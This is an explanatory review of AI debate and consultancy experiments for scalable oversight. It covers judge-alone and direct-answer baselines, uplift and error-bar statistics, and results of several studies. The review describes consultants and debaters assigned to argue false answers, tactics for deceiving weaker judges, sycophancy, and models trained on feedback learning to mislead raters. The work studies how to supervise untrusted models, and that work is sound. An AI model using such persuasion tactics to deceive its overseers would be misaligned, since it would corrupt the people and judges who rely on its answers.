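# Judge-alone and direct-answer baselines in AI debate and consultancy studies

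## Debate, consultancy and the conditions they are compared with

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems that are more capable than the person or program checking them. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposing answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a human or a smaller model, reads the exchange and picks an answer. Researchers test debate on questions with known answers and measure how often the judge picks the right one. This accuracy means little by itself, so they compare it with the accuracy of another arrangement, usually consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer the experimenters gave it. In two simpler arrangements, no model argues. Either the judge answers unaided, or the strong model's own answer is accepted without a judge.

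Debate is one response to the problem of scalable oversight, which *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes as supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task requires. The problem already arises in ordinary work. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives these examples: only an expert can confirm the solution to a graduate physics problem, a literature review takes a long time to evaluate, and a race condition in code (a fault that depends on the order in which parallel processes run) is easy to overlook.

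The difficulty matters most in training. Developers train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model according to people's ratings of its outputs. If the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, training will teach the model merely to sound truthful, as Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The problem remains when an AI judge replaces the human raters. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) consider it natural for developers to use one generation of model to grade the next, in which case the grader is weaker than the model it grades.

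### The 2018 proposal

The idea of using debate for this purpose goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which starts from what a human supervisor can do. For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour and the system can imitate it. For others, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip, nobody can demonstrate the behaviour but anyone can recognise success. In harder cases, an answer's flaws are too subtle for a person to notice. A second system could point them out, but a person may be unable to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, in which case the criticism itself needs to be criticised, and so on. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point that the human can judge.

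The game has five steps:

1. Both agents see the question.
2. Each agent states an answer.
3. The agents take turns making short statements.
4. A human reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. Each agent's training pushes it to win as often as it can, and one agent's win is the other's loss.

In the paper's example, two agents debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If both agents play well, the judge can decide from this one line of argument without weighing everything there is to know about Alaska and Bali, because an agent with a better objection would have used it.

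All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They regard whether this is true in any given setting as an empirical question. If it is, they hope that the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

They also offer an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. In place of the human is an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q. If H computes the answer H(q) alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If one powerful agent supplies evidence x and H only checks it, the formula is ∃x H(q, x), "there is an x that H accepts", and the class becomes NP. If an opponent may then reply with any y, the formula becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), "there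 is an x that H accepts whatever the reply y". Each further turn adds another quantifier. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can be enough. Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this process until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. In this idealised setting, a judge with one adviser can settle every problem that a judge alone can, and more, while a judge with two opposed advisers can settle all of those and more still. Irving and colleagues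 warn that these are only analogies. The analogies assume perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes on the small final step, and neither assumption is safe with people or language models.

Later experiments mostly differ from the original proposal in two ways. First, the proposal lets agents choose their own answers, even the same one, whereas experimenters usually assign one agent the right answer and the other a wrong one. Irving and colleagues did this in their own first experiment, reasoning that if honesty beats any liar, it is the winning strategy. Second, the proposal uses debate to train the agents, and after training the user can take an agent's opening answer and skip the debate. Most experiments instead prompt existing models to debate and measure how well a judge does with the transcript.

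### One question under six conditions

Arnesen and colleagues print a sample debate about a short story. The judge must decide whether a family is travelling together because they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets or because they see a chance to make money. The strong model has read the story and the judge has not.

A judge working alone sees the question and the two options and has to choose. If the question is about an invented story, the judge can do little better than guess, unless it is a language model that was trained on the story. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) included this condition in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* partly to detect such cases. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) give a more general reason for it in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*: a judge who answers correctly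 after a debate may have known the answer beforehand. Their own solution is to ask each judge for an answer before the debate starts.

In assigned consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced as a baseline for debate, the judge hears from one expert. The experimenters assign this consultant an answer to defend, and half the time they assign the wrong one, to imitate a worst case of RLHF. A consultant assigned the money answer might quote the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he once made, whether or not the money is relevant to the journey. The judge can usually ask questions before choosing between the two answers. Michael and colleagues let the consultant write twice as much per turn as a debater, so that the judge gets the same amount of argument per round in both protocols. Khan and colleagues run a consultancy for each of the two answers and average the judge's accuracy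 over both.

In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it would itself give. This is close to everyday use of a chatbot, where, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes, a person has to decide whether to accept one model's answer. Fabien Roger coined the term in *Open consultancy* (2024) for a scheme that trains the consultant to be as convincing as possible and then, on new questions, takes the side it picks as the final answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues use the term more loosely in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), dropping the special training and keeping a judge who reads the argument and may reject it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues note the difference in *Confirmation bias* (2025) and follow the looser usage, which has become the common one in experiments. Roger considers the training essential to a strong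 baseline, so a result against the looser version may not hold against his.

In a debate, two copies of the strong model each defend one option. In the sample, one debater quotes a family member called Reba, who looks forward to building up a community with plenty of children, and the other quotes the grandfather on his fortune. Each writes an opening speech without seeing the opponent's, then a second speech disputing what the opponent's quotation proves. The judge reads all four speeches and decides. The 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also includes a variant called open debate, in which one debater defends the answer it would give and the other defends the remaining option.

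The last two conditions contain no advocacy. A full-information judge reads the story and answers the question, which gives a reasonable upper bound on how well the same judge could do from excerpts and arguments. In the direct-answer baseline, the strong model reads the story and gives the final answer without a judge.

| Condition | What the judge sees | Who chose the answer being defended | Whose answer counts |
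|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | Question and options | Nobody defends one | Judge's |
| Assigned consultancy | The same, plus one side's argument | Experimenters; wrong half the time | Judge's |
| Open consultancy | The same, plus one side's argument | The strong model | Judge's |
| Debate | The same, plus arguments for both options | Experimenters; one debater per option | Judge's |
| Full-information judge | Question, options and the whole story | Nobody defends one | Judge's |
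| Direct answer | No judge takes part | Nobody defends one | Strong model's |

### Knowing more and reasoning better

In the example of the family, the strong model's only advantage is that it has read the story. This is an information gap. Irving and colleagues suggested the design as a substitute for debaters that could out-think a human judge, since no model could yet do so on most tasks. In their first experiment, two agents saw a picture of a handwritten digit that was hidden from the judge. Each agent named a digit, and they then took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, up to a total of four or six.

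In debates about stories, the debaters reveal parts of the text by quoting it. The stories used by Michael and colleagues average about 27,700 characters, and each debater may quote at most 250 characters per turn, so the two debaters together can reveal up to 1.8% of an average story per round. The interface marks exact quotations as genuine, so a dishonest debater can choose misleading quotations but cannot pass off invented ones as real.

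In a mathematics problem, by contrast, the debaters have no information that the judge lacks. In one task from the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the judge and the debaters all see a school word problem and two short programs, one of which computes the right number. Any advantage the debaters have must come from skill or knowledge, so this is a capability gap. The same study uses GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, in two ways. In the plain version, everyone sees the same question. In the other, the debaters also get an expert's explanation of the correct answer, and the judge sees only the parts of it that they quote.

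What the baselines mean depends on the kind of gap. When the story is hidden, the judge alone has almost no evidence, and even a mediocre debate may help by revealing relevant passages. With the word problem, the judge alone already has all the information needed to find the answer. The judge-alone and full-information conditions are therefore the same, and the debate has to contribute something other than access to the evidence. This second case looks more like the long-run problem. Kenton and colleagues expect superhuman systems to differ from people in mathematics, logic, creativity and factual knowledge, and Khan and colleagues list as a limitation of their own work that their strong and weak parties differ only in access to a text.

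Capability gaps are harder to set up than information gaps, because an experimenter can hide a story completely but has to find a pair of models in which one is better at the task. Carro and colleagues rely on general benchmark rankings to choose their debater and judges. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, measure how often each model solves the task on its own. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the model in training starts slightly behind its judge at solving the problems and overtakes it after a little training.

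### Names for the same thing

Nearly every research group has its own names for these conditions, and some of the names are misleading. The "expert judge" of Khan and colleagues differs from their "naive judge" only in having read the story. Bowman and colleagues, whose participants chatted freely with a model before answering, call the judge-alone condition "Unassisted Human" and the direct answer "Model". *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports the judge-alone score as people's accuracy "initially", before they read anything.

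"Direct QA" (direct question answering) is the most confusing term. Kenton and colleagues (2024) use it as a baseline, where it means the judge's unaided answer. But they also ask the consultant the question "under direct QA" to find out which side an open consultant would pick, and there it means the strong model's answer. Elasky and colleagues use the term for both but add a letter, so JDQA is the judge's rate of solving problems and DDQA is the debater's. A statement that debate beats direct QA could thus mean that the judge did better with the arguments than without them, or that the judge ended up more accurate than the model that supplied them.

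| Term | Also appears as |
|---|---|
| Judge-alone baseline | "naive" (Khan and colleagues); "QA without article", "direct QA" (Kenton and colleagues, 2024); "Unassisted Human" (Bowman and colleagues); "blind" in some other papers |
| Direct-answer baseline | "Model" (Bowman and colleagues); "DDQA" (Elasky and colleagues); "the LLM's guess" (Recchia and colleagues) |
| Full-information judge | "expert judge" (Khan and colleagues); "QA with article" (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) |
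| Assigned consultancy | "consultancy" (Michael and colleagues); "single consultancy" (Arnesen and colleagues) |
| Open consultancy | "arguments absent" (Recchia and colleagues); roughly, "Human + Model" (Bowman and colleagues) |

Arnesen and colleagues add two hybrids. In "double consultancy", the judge reads a consultant's case for each option side by side, but neither consultant has seen the other's case, so neither can rebut it. "Ensembled consultancy" averages two separate judgments, one for each case.

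The table omits JDQA because solving a problem from scratch is a different task from checking a solution, which is what the judge does in the experiments of Elasky and colleagues. The judge sees one proposed solution and decides whether it is correct, rather than choosing between two options. In place of a second debater there is a critic, a model that comments on the proposal and may agree or disagree with it. JDQA therefore indicates how hard the problems are for the judge, but not how well it would check answers unaided. The closest equivalent to the judge alone is Elasky and colleagues' "openings-only consultancy", in which the judge sees the problem and the proposed answer but no argument about it. The single-player baseline in the 2026 study by Kenton and colleagues, RLAIF-A, is similar in that the judge reads the question and the strong model's written solution, with no critic.

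### Two questions about the transcript

Comparing debate with consultancy can show which kind of argument helps a judge more. Testing whether the judge needed an argument at all requires comparing the judge's accuracy with the transcript to the judge's accuracy alone. If the judge is at least as accurate alone, the debate takes extra time and computation without improving accuracy.

Studies should also compare the judge's accuracy after reading the transcript with the accuracy of the strong model's own answers. Recchia and colleagues call for such tests against "simple deference to the model under evaluation". A judge who is less accurate than the model has replaced correct answers with wrong ones more often than the reverse. However, deference offers no protection against a strong model that answers dishonestly, and experiments with cooperative models will tend to make it look safer than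 it is.

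## What each comparison measures

The following results come from an invented study. Every question has two possible answers, and the strong model, the judge and the questions stay the same throughout.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Strong model's direct answer | 84% |
| Debate | 74% |
| Judge alone | 70% |
| Assigned consultancy, overall | 65% |
| Assigned consultancy, consultant defends the right answer | 85% |
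| Assigned consultancy, consultant defends the wrong answer | 45% |

With debate, the judge's accuracy is 9 points higher than with consultancy, 4 points higher than when judging alone, and 10 points lower than that of the strong model's direct answers. A researcher could truthfully report any of these as the main result. Compared with judging alone, debate raised accuracy by 4 points and consultancy lowered it by 5. More than half of debate's lead over consultancy therefore comes from consultancy making the judge less accurate, which readers can't tell from the 9-point difference alone.

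### Uplift

The 4 points are the uplift:

uplift = judge accuracy with the transcript − judge accuracy alone

This is a net figure. The debates may have corrected 4% of the judge's answers and spoiled none, or corrected 12% and spoiled 8%. In the second case, a better judge who made only the corrections would gain 12 points instead of 4. To count both kinds of change, researchers need the same judge's answers with and without the debate, as in the study by Carro and colleagues. That study also uses the same debater throughout, so that any variation in the capability gap comes from the judge.

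The subtraction is fair only if the transcript is the only difference between the two conditions. For example, if the judge model wrote out its reasoning before answering in one condition but not the other, the uplift would mix the effect of the debate with the effect of the prompt. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that writing out the reasoning either made no significant difference to their judges' accuracy or reduced it.

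### Performance gap recovered

A judge who scores 95% alone can gain at most 5 points, while one who is guessing between two options can gain 50. To allow for this, Khan and colleagues also report the uplift as a share of the gain that was available:

performance gap recovered = (protocol − judge alone) / (full-information judge − judge alone)

If the judge in the invented study scores 80% after reading the source text, the available gain is 10 points. Debate recovers 4 of them, or 40%. The corresponding figure is −50% for consultancy and 140% for the strong model's direct answer. The direct answer exceeds 100% because the formula uses the judge's score with the text as the ceiling, and the strong model scores higher than that.

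*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 for experiments in which a strong model learns from a weak model's labels. In those experiments, the floor is the weak model's performance and the ceiling is the performance of the strong model trained on correct labels. Khan and colleagues keep the formula, but their floor is the judge's accuracy without the story and their ceiling is the judge's accuracy with it. Their figure of about 60% for debate therefore means that reading the debate gave the judge about 60% of the benefit of reading the story, not that the judge came 60% of the way to the strong model's accuracy.

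Dividing by a small gap magnifies errors. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a weak model score of 11.4% on 500 mathematics problems and a ceiling of 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 points. One problem changes accuracy by 0.2 points and performance gap recovered by 2.4 points. In the invented study, the gap is 10 points, so dividing by it makes any error in the uplift ten times as large.

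The floor can be higher than the supposed ceiling. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), a weak model scored 89.4% on a test of everyday reasoning, and the ceiling was 89.1%. The paper treats the measure as invalid in such cases and leaves the entry blank.

When no text is hidden, the floor and the ceiling are the same condition, so the formula divides by zero. A researcher could instead use the strong model's accuracy as the ceiling. In the invented study this would give 4/14, or 29%, but that figure would not be comparable with one calculated by Khan and colleagues' method. The plain uplift doesn't need a ceiling, so it is safer to compare across tasks.

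### The judge who always agrees

Accuracy in assigned consultancy is an average over two situations:

accuracy = ½ × (accuracy with a right consultant) + ½ × (accuracy with a wrong consultant)

In the invented study this is (85 + 45)/2 = 65%. A judge who accepts whatever the consultant argues would score 100% when the consultant argues for the right answer and 0% when it argues for the wrong one, for an average of (100 + 0)/2 = 50%, the same as tossing a coin. In open consultancy the consultant defends its own answer, which is right on 84% of questions, so the same judge would score 84%.

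Assigned consultancy thus penalises agreement heavily. This matters because, as Recchia and colleagues note, the setting may itself lead judges to trust a machine's advice too readily, a tendency called automation bias. In open consultancy, by contrast, a judge who pays no attention can score very well, so a high score doesn't show whether the judge would notice a mistake. The same problem arises when a judge marks proposed answers as right or wrong and most of them are right, which is a reason to use macro-F1, a score that gives both kinds of answer equal weight.

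The two consultancy accuracies can also be used to roughly predict accuracy in open consultancy. If the judge were still correct 85% of the time with a right consultant and 45% with a wrong one, and the consultant were right 84% of the time, accuracy would be 0.84 × 85 + 0.16 × 45, or about 79%. That is 5 points above debate, whereas assigned consultancy was 9 points below debate. The prediction is probably a little too high, because Kenton and colleagues found that judges do worse against a wrong consultant in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy. They suspect that the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average.

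In a reply to *Open consultancy*, a researcher who ran such experiments explains that they made the consultant wrong half the time to compare how much useful information a judge gets from each protocol. A judge who knows that the consultant is 90% accurate can score 90% by simply deferring, without any supervision, which leaves little room for differences between protocols to show. Starting both protocols from even odds makes an effect easier to see. The researcher adds that nobody would want to use consultancy with even odds to answer real questions.

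### When judging beats trusting

Let q be the probability that the strong model is right. Trusting it gives an accuracy of q. Alternatively, a judge reviews the answer and has the final word. Let c be the probability that the judge is right when the model is right, and w the probability that the judge is right when the model is wrong. The judge's accuracy is then qc + (1 − q)w, and judging beats trusting when

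qc + (1 − q)w > q

Subtracting qc from both sides gives

(1 − q)w > q(1 − c)

The left side represents the model's errors that the judge repairs, and the right side represents the correct answers that the judge rejects. For example, if q = 0.84 and c = 0.90, the model gets 840 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge rejects 84 of those answers. For a net gain, the judge has to repair more than 84 of the model's 160 errors, so w must exceed 84/160, or 0.525.

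The required w rises steeply as the strong model improves:

| Strong model's accuracy (q) | w must exceed, if c = 0.95 | w must exceed, if c = 0.90 | w must exceed, if c = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 84% | 0.263 | 0.525 | Impossible |
| 95% | 0.95 | Impossible | Impossible |

If a judge keeps 90% of a model's right answers and corrects half of its wrong ones, a model that is right 60% of the time improves to 74%. The same judge lowers the accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time to 88%, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to get wrong.

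The debate result of 74% could come from a judge with c = 0.80 and w = 0.425. Over 1,000 questions, this judge rejects 168 correct answers and repairs 68 errors, a net loss of 100. If c stayed at 0.80, even a judge who repaired every error would reach only 83.2%. In this case, stopping the judge from rejecting correct answers would help more than making the judge better at catching errors.

The condition can also be written as a comparison of two ratios:

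w / (1 − c) > q / (1 − q)

The left side is how many times more often the judge rejects a wrong answer than a right one. The right side is the odds that the model is right. In the invented consultancy, the judge rejects 45% of wrong consultants and 15% of right ones, a ratio of 3. With even odds, any ratio above 1 beats constant agreement, and the judge scores 65% against 50%. When the model is 84% accurate, the odds are 5.25 to 1, so a ratio of 3 is too low. The judge's predicted score is 79%, while constant agreement would score 84%. So a judge can score above chance in assigned consultancy and still make a good model's answers less accurate.

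*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people who take advice from an AI with a rational decision-maker facing the same task, and splits their shortfall into two parts. One part arises because people follow the advice too often or too rarely, and the other because they fail to distinguish the cases in which they should follow it from those in which they should not. Judges can fall short in either way. Telling a judge how accurate the model is might help with the first problem but would do little for the second.

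In an assigned debate, the judge cannot simply trust the strong model, because both answers have an advocate and the judge does not know which one the model would have chosen. If debate is 10 points less accurate than the model's direct answer, that is a disadvantage of using debate, but it does not prove that the judge evaluated the debate badly.

### Why a transcript should not lower accuracy

A judge who reads a debate has everything the unaided judge had, and could get the unaided score by ignoring the debate. A judge who made the best possible use of the transcript could therefore score no lower than the judge alone.

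Suppose that before reading anything, a judge gives option A a 70% chance of being right, and that such estimates are accurate on average. Half of the debates then raise the estimate to 95%, and the other half lower it to 45%. The judge keeps option A in the first half and switches to option B, now 55% likely, in the second. Accuracy rises to (95 + 55)/2 = 75%. If the debates had moved the estimate only to 80% or 60%, the judge would have chosen A every time and accuracy would have stayed at 70%. The judge changes its answer only when another option has become more likely, so new evidence cannot lower accuracy on average.

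Torsell (2024) discusses the general form of this result in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a coherent agent, roughly one whose beliefs and choices follow the rules of probability and expected value, always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Frank Ramsey had anticipated the proof in an unpublished note, and Hosiasson in a 1931 paper.

The argument assumes that the judge interprets the evidence correctly. In a debate, this includes allowing for the fact that one side is assigned to defend a false answer and will make it sound as convincing as possible. If accuracy falls by more than chance can explain, and the two conditions are otherwise alike, the judge must be misinterpreting the evidence.

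Khan and colleagues found several such faults in their model judges. The judges preferred longer arguments even when they were worse, favoured an answer because of its position, were overconfident, and sometimes believed quotations that the interface had marked as unverified. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 debates about artificial logic puzzles in which their strongest judge chose wrongly. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The honest debater had often pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case, but the judge did not take this into account. The sample is small, but better arguments might not have helped in those cases.

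They also examined 12 mistaken verdicts on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tempt models to repeat common misconceptions. Six of the questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had won by choosing a convenient interpretation, so it is debatable whether the judge or the question was at fault.

Kenton and colleagues suggest that training prepares current models better for answering questions directly than for judging debates. If so, a negative uplift may result more from the particular judge than from debate, and might disappear if the judge were trained for the task.

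### How much of a difference is chance

All of these comparisons use a limited number of questions, and a different set would have given somewhat different results. The standard error for an accuracy p measured on n independent questions is √(p(1 − p)/n) (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). With p = 0.70 and n = 128, this is about 4.05 percentage points. For the difference between two conditions tested on separate sets of questions, the two errors combine as √(4.05² + 4.05²), or 5.7 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95% range, so two equally good conditions will differ by chance by up to about 11 points in 95% of such comparisons.

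These sample sizes are realistic. Kenton and colleagues use 128 questions per task, and pooling their five text-only tasks without a hidden source gives 640, which narrows the range to about 5 points. An uplift of 4 points over the judge alone would still be inconclusive, but a lead of 9 points over consultancy would be clear. A study can therefore be large enough to show that debate beats consultancy but too small to show whether it beats the judge alone. An inconclusive result is not evidence that debate and the judge alone are equally accurate. With 128 questions in each condition, a measured uplift of 4 points is compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 15.

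Researchers can do better by using the same questions in both conditions and comparing the results question by question. Some questions are easy with or without a debate, and in a paired comparison these no longer add noise. Each question counts as +1 if the debate corrected the judge's answer, −1 if it spoiled it, and 0 if the judge was right both times or wrong both times. The uplift is the average of these values, and its standard error is

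√((a + b − (a − b)²)/n)

where a is the share of answers corrected and b the share spoiled. If debate corrects 12% and spoils 8%, the 95% range is 7.7 points either way with 128 questions and 3.5 points with 640. The uplift of 4 points is now distinguishable from zero in the larger study, without a single additional question.

Pairing helps less when the judge's answers change more often, because it works only to the extent that the two sets of answers are correlated. If debate corrected 22% of answers and turned 18% from right to wrong, the uplift would still be 4 points, but the new answers would be almost unrelated to the original ones, and the range with 128 questions would be back to 11 points.

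Kenton and colleagues use a paired test. For each pair of protocols, they randomly swap the two results within questions 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled data produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

A study should also include enough questions to have a good chance of detecting the effect it is designed to find. By Miller's formula, a paired comparison needs about 970 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point uplift, if the debates correct 12% of answers and change 8% from right to wrong. An unpaired comparison needs nearly 2,000 questions per condition.

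Asking the judge each question several times can reduce the noise further, because a language model may answer differently on each attempt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a programming test with 164 questions. To be statistically significant, a difference between two models has to be about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and only 2 to 4 in a paired one that averages over many attempts. Wang compares different models rather than one judge with and without a debate, so the reductions may differ here. For a debate, each new attempt should also include a new transcript, since the debaters' arguments vary too.

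Judging the same question again, however, does not add a new question to the sample. Kenton and colleagues put most questions to the judge twice, with the options in the opposite order the second time, and they rightly average the two results before calculating their error bars. Questions about the same story are also not fully independent. Miller found that allowing for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error on one reading test but added only 10% on another. Researchers apparently often overlook this kind of dependence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

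## Why beating consultancy is a low bar

Michael and colleagues designed assigned consultancy in 2023 as a pessimistic model of how developers train AI systems on human feedback. Later studies adopted it as their baseline, and debate usually beats it. That result is weaker evidence for debate than it sounds, because a consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time can leave the judge no better off than having no consultant.

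### A worst case of training on human feedback

When raters reward whatever sounds right, training may unintentionally produce a model that misleads people. Michael and colleagues saw early signs of this in sycophancy, models' tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. They expected the problem to become more common and harder to detect as models became more knowledgeable and better at arguing. They created it artificially, by telling the consultant to defend a wrong answer, rather than waiting for that to happen.

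They acknowledge that this differs from real training in two ways. The consultant's dishonesty is deliberate, and a model trained on human feedback may well be right more than half the time. They had the consultant argue for the right answer exactly half the time to match the even odds of a debate. Recchia and colleagues note that this design gives equal statistical power to examine good and bad advice. If the model chose its own answers and was right 90% of the time, 100 questions would contain only about ten cases of bad advice.

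### Human debaters and human consultants

Michael and colleagues used human debaters because they wanted the most skilled debaters they could find. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The questions were about science-fiction stories and came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. The researchers kept only hard questions, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. They paired each right answer with the wrong answer that readers found most tempting.

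The judges never saw the story. They gave a probability for each answer at the start and again after every round, and decided when to stop. Their score was

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the final probability they gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. The researchers also ran both protocols with GPT-4 in place of the human experts, while keeping human judges.

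| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | −1.16 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by 10 points (p = 0.04). The size of this lead is very uncertain, since its 95% range by Miller's formula runs from about zero to about 20 points. The comparison was also not fully controlled. The researchers began collecting debates in February 2023 but didn't develop consultancy until June, and by then some participants had changed. The result was still just significant after they adjusted for differences between judges (p = 0.0487).

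Debate led consultancy even though its judges saw less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8% in a consultancy. Consultants quoted more text per round than the two debaters combined, and consultancies lasted longer, at 4.0 rounds on average compared with 2.7. Debate's lead came from which passages judges saw and whether anyone challenged the expert's account of them.

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultancies were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with an honest consultant. In 52% of all mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In feedback sessions, participants discussed the tactic of telling the judge that the story contained no evidence for the other answer. A judge could respond by asking for longer quotations or for passages from random parts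 of the story, but had to guess where to look. In a debate, the opponent has read the story and can supply the missing passage, but in 46% of mistaken debates the honest side had not made good use of the available evidence.

GPT-4 produced the opposite pattern. Judges were right 74% of the time when it defended the right answer and 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can spot a consultant who lies badly but are left in doubt by an honest one who argues poorly. Judges may therefore have been so accurate with AI consultancy because GPT-4 lied badly in 2023. There were so few sessions that the results are consistent with AI debate being anywhere from about 15 points worse than AI consultancy to 10 points better.

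In Michael and colleagues' study, replacing GPT-4 with skilled human experts raised judges' accuracy from 78% to 84% in debate and lowered it from 80% to 74% in consultancy. They take this as evidence that debate improves with the experts' skill while consultancy gets worse. Neither AI result differed significantly from either human result, so the data are only weak evidence of such a trend. However, Khan and colleagues later found that more persuasive AI consultants lowered judges' accuracy.

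Michael and colleagues had no separate judge-alone condition and compared their results with chance, which is 50%. The judges' opening probabilities support that choice. In 91% of debates the judge began between 45% and 55%, and in 97% between 35% and 65%. A judge alone would thus have been close to guessing, so human debate raised accuracy by about 34 percentage points and human consultancy by about 24. In this study, then, debate's lead did not come from consultancy making judges less accurate than they would have been alone. The researchers estimate the highest achievable accuracy at 92.5%, based on how often the debaters thought the official answer was correct. Debate therefore achieved 80% of the possible gain over chance, and consultancy 56%.

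Consultancy looks worse when measured by the judges' scores. A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would have scored log₂(0.5) = −1, which is better than the average in every condition except human debate. The penalty for extra rounds accounts for about 0.2 of the −1.24 in human consultancy, and without it the average would still be only about −1. Confident mistakes must explain the rest, because this score penalizes them heavily. A judge who gives the right answer 1% loses 6.6 points, while one who gives it 99% loses almost nothing. Judges in human consultancy were therefore right far more often than chance, but so overconfident that their stated probabilities were of little use.

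### Consultants who have to argue for the wrong answer

The main objection to assigned consultancy is that its rules handicap it. In half the sessions the judge hears only the case for a false answer, whereas in a debate the judge always also hears the case for the true one. Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. They would consider the evidence for debate strong if debate clearly beat the judge alone or, on questions about a text, matched a judge who had read the text. Elasky and colleagues also consider the baseline artificially weak when a model must defend an answer it would not give.

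In two experiments with human judges, a protocol could have beaten consultancy just by leaving the judges' opinions unchanged, because judges were slightly less accurate after a consultancy than before it. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, their accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Carro and colleagues measured a drop from 51.25% to 48.75%, a difference well within chance.

Defenders of the consultancy baseline reply that a supervisor cannot assume the adviser is honest. If a model is right 90% of the time today, the supervisor can infer little from that about a future model that has learned to mislead its raters.

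*Open consultancy* challenges this reply. In Roger's version, training rewards the consultant for convincing the judge. If the best argument for the right answer is more convincing than the best argument for the wrong one, a consultant that wants reward will choose the right answer, whatever its motives. Assigned consultancy beats chance only under the same condition. When the two arguments are equally convincing, a hostile consultant could choose the wrong answer every time. Assigning sides at random would limit the judge's errors to 50%, which is no better than tossing a coin, and Roger argues that someone who knew they were in this situation should not consult an AI at all.

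A commenter on the post doubts that true arguments are reliably more convincing when the judge hears only one side. The commenter could write plausible arguments that √3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a judge who heard just one might accept it, whereas a judge who heard both would have to choose. The results of Michael and colleagues fit Roger's assumption better, since judges accepted about 88% of honest human consultants' answers and 40% of dishonest ones. But those consultants were students and researchers, and the gap might narrow with a far more skilled persuader.

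In the same discussion, Roger accepts assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for researchers trying to make debate work. This baseline isolates what a second expert adds when the first cannot be trusted. But Roger thinks someone deciding how best to use an untrusted expert should compare debate with the strongest alternative that is also robust to dishonesty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proposes another alternative to relying on a consultant's persuasiveness, in which a single model's answer is accepted only if it passes specific checks, each with a limited chance of letting a false claim through.

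### Letting the judge hear both consultants

If consultancy is weak because the judge hears only one side, an obvious remedy is to give the judge a consultant for each side. Arnesen and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on 433 hard QuALITY questions. Their debaters and consultants were versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and could read the story. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, could not. The original GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the consultant 72% of the time, so the researchers first trained it on human verdicts from earlier studies to make it less credulous and its probabilities more accurate.

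In single consultancy, one consultant gives two speeches for its assigned answer and the judge states a probability. Ensembled consultancy adds three steps:

1. A consultant argues for answer A, and the judge states how likely A is to be right.
2. In a separate session, a consultant argues for answer B, and the judge states how likely B is to be right.
3. The researchers convert both figures into probabilities for the same answer and average them.

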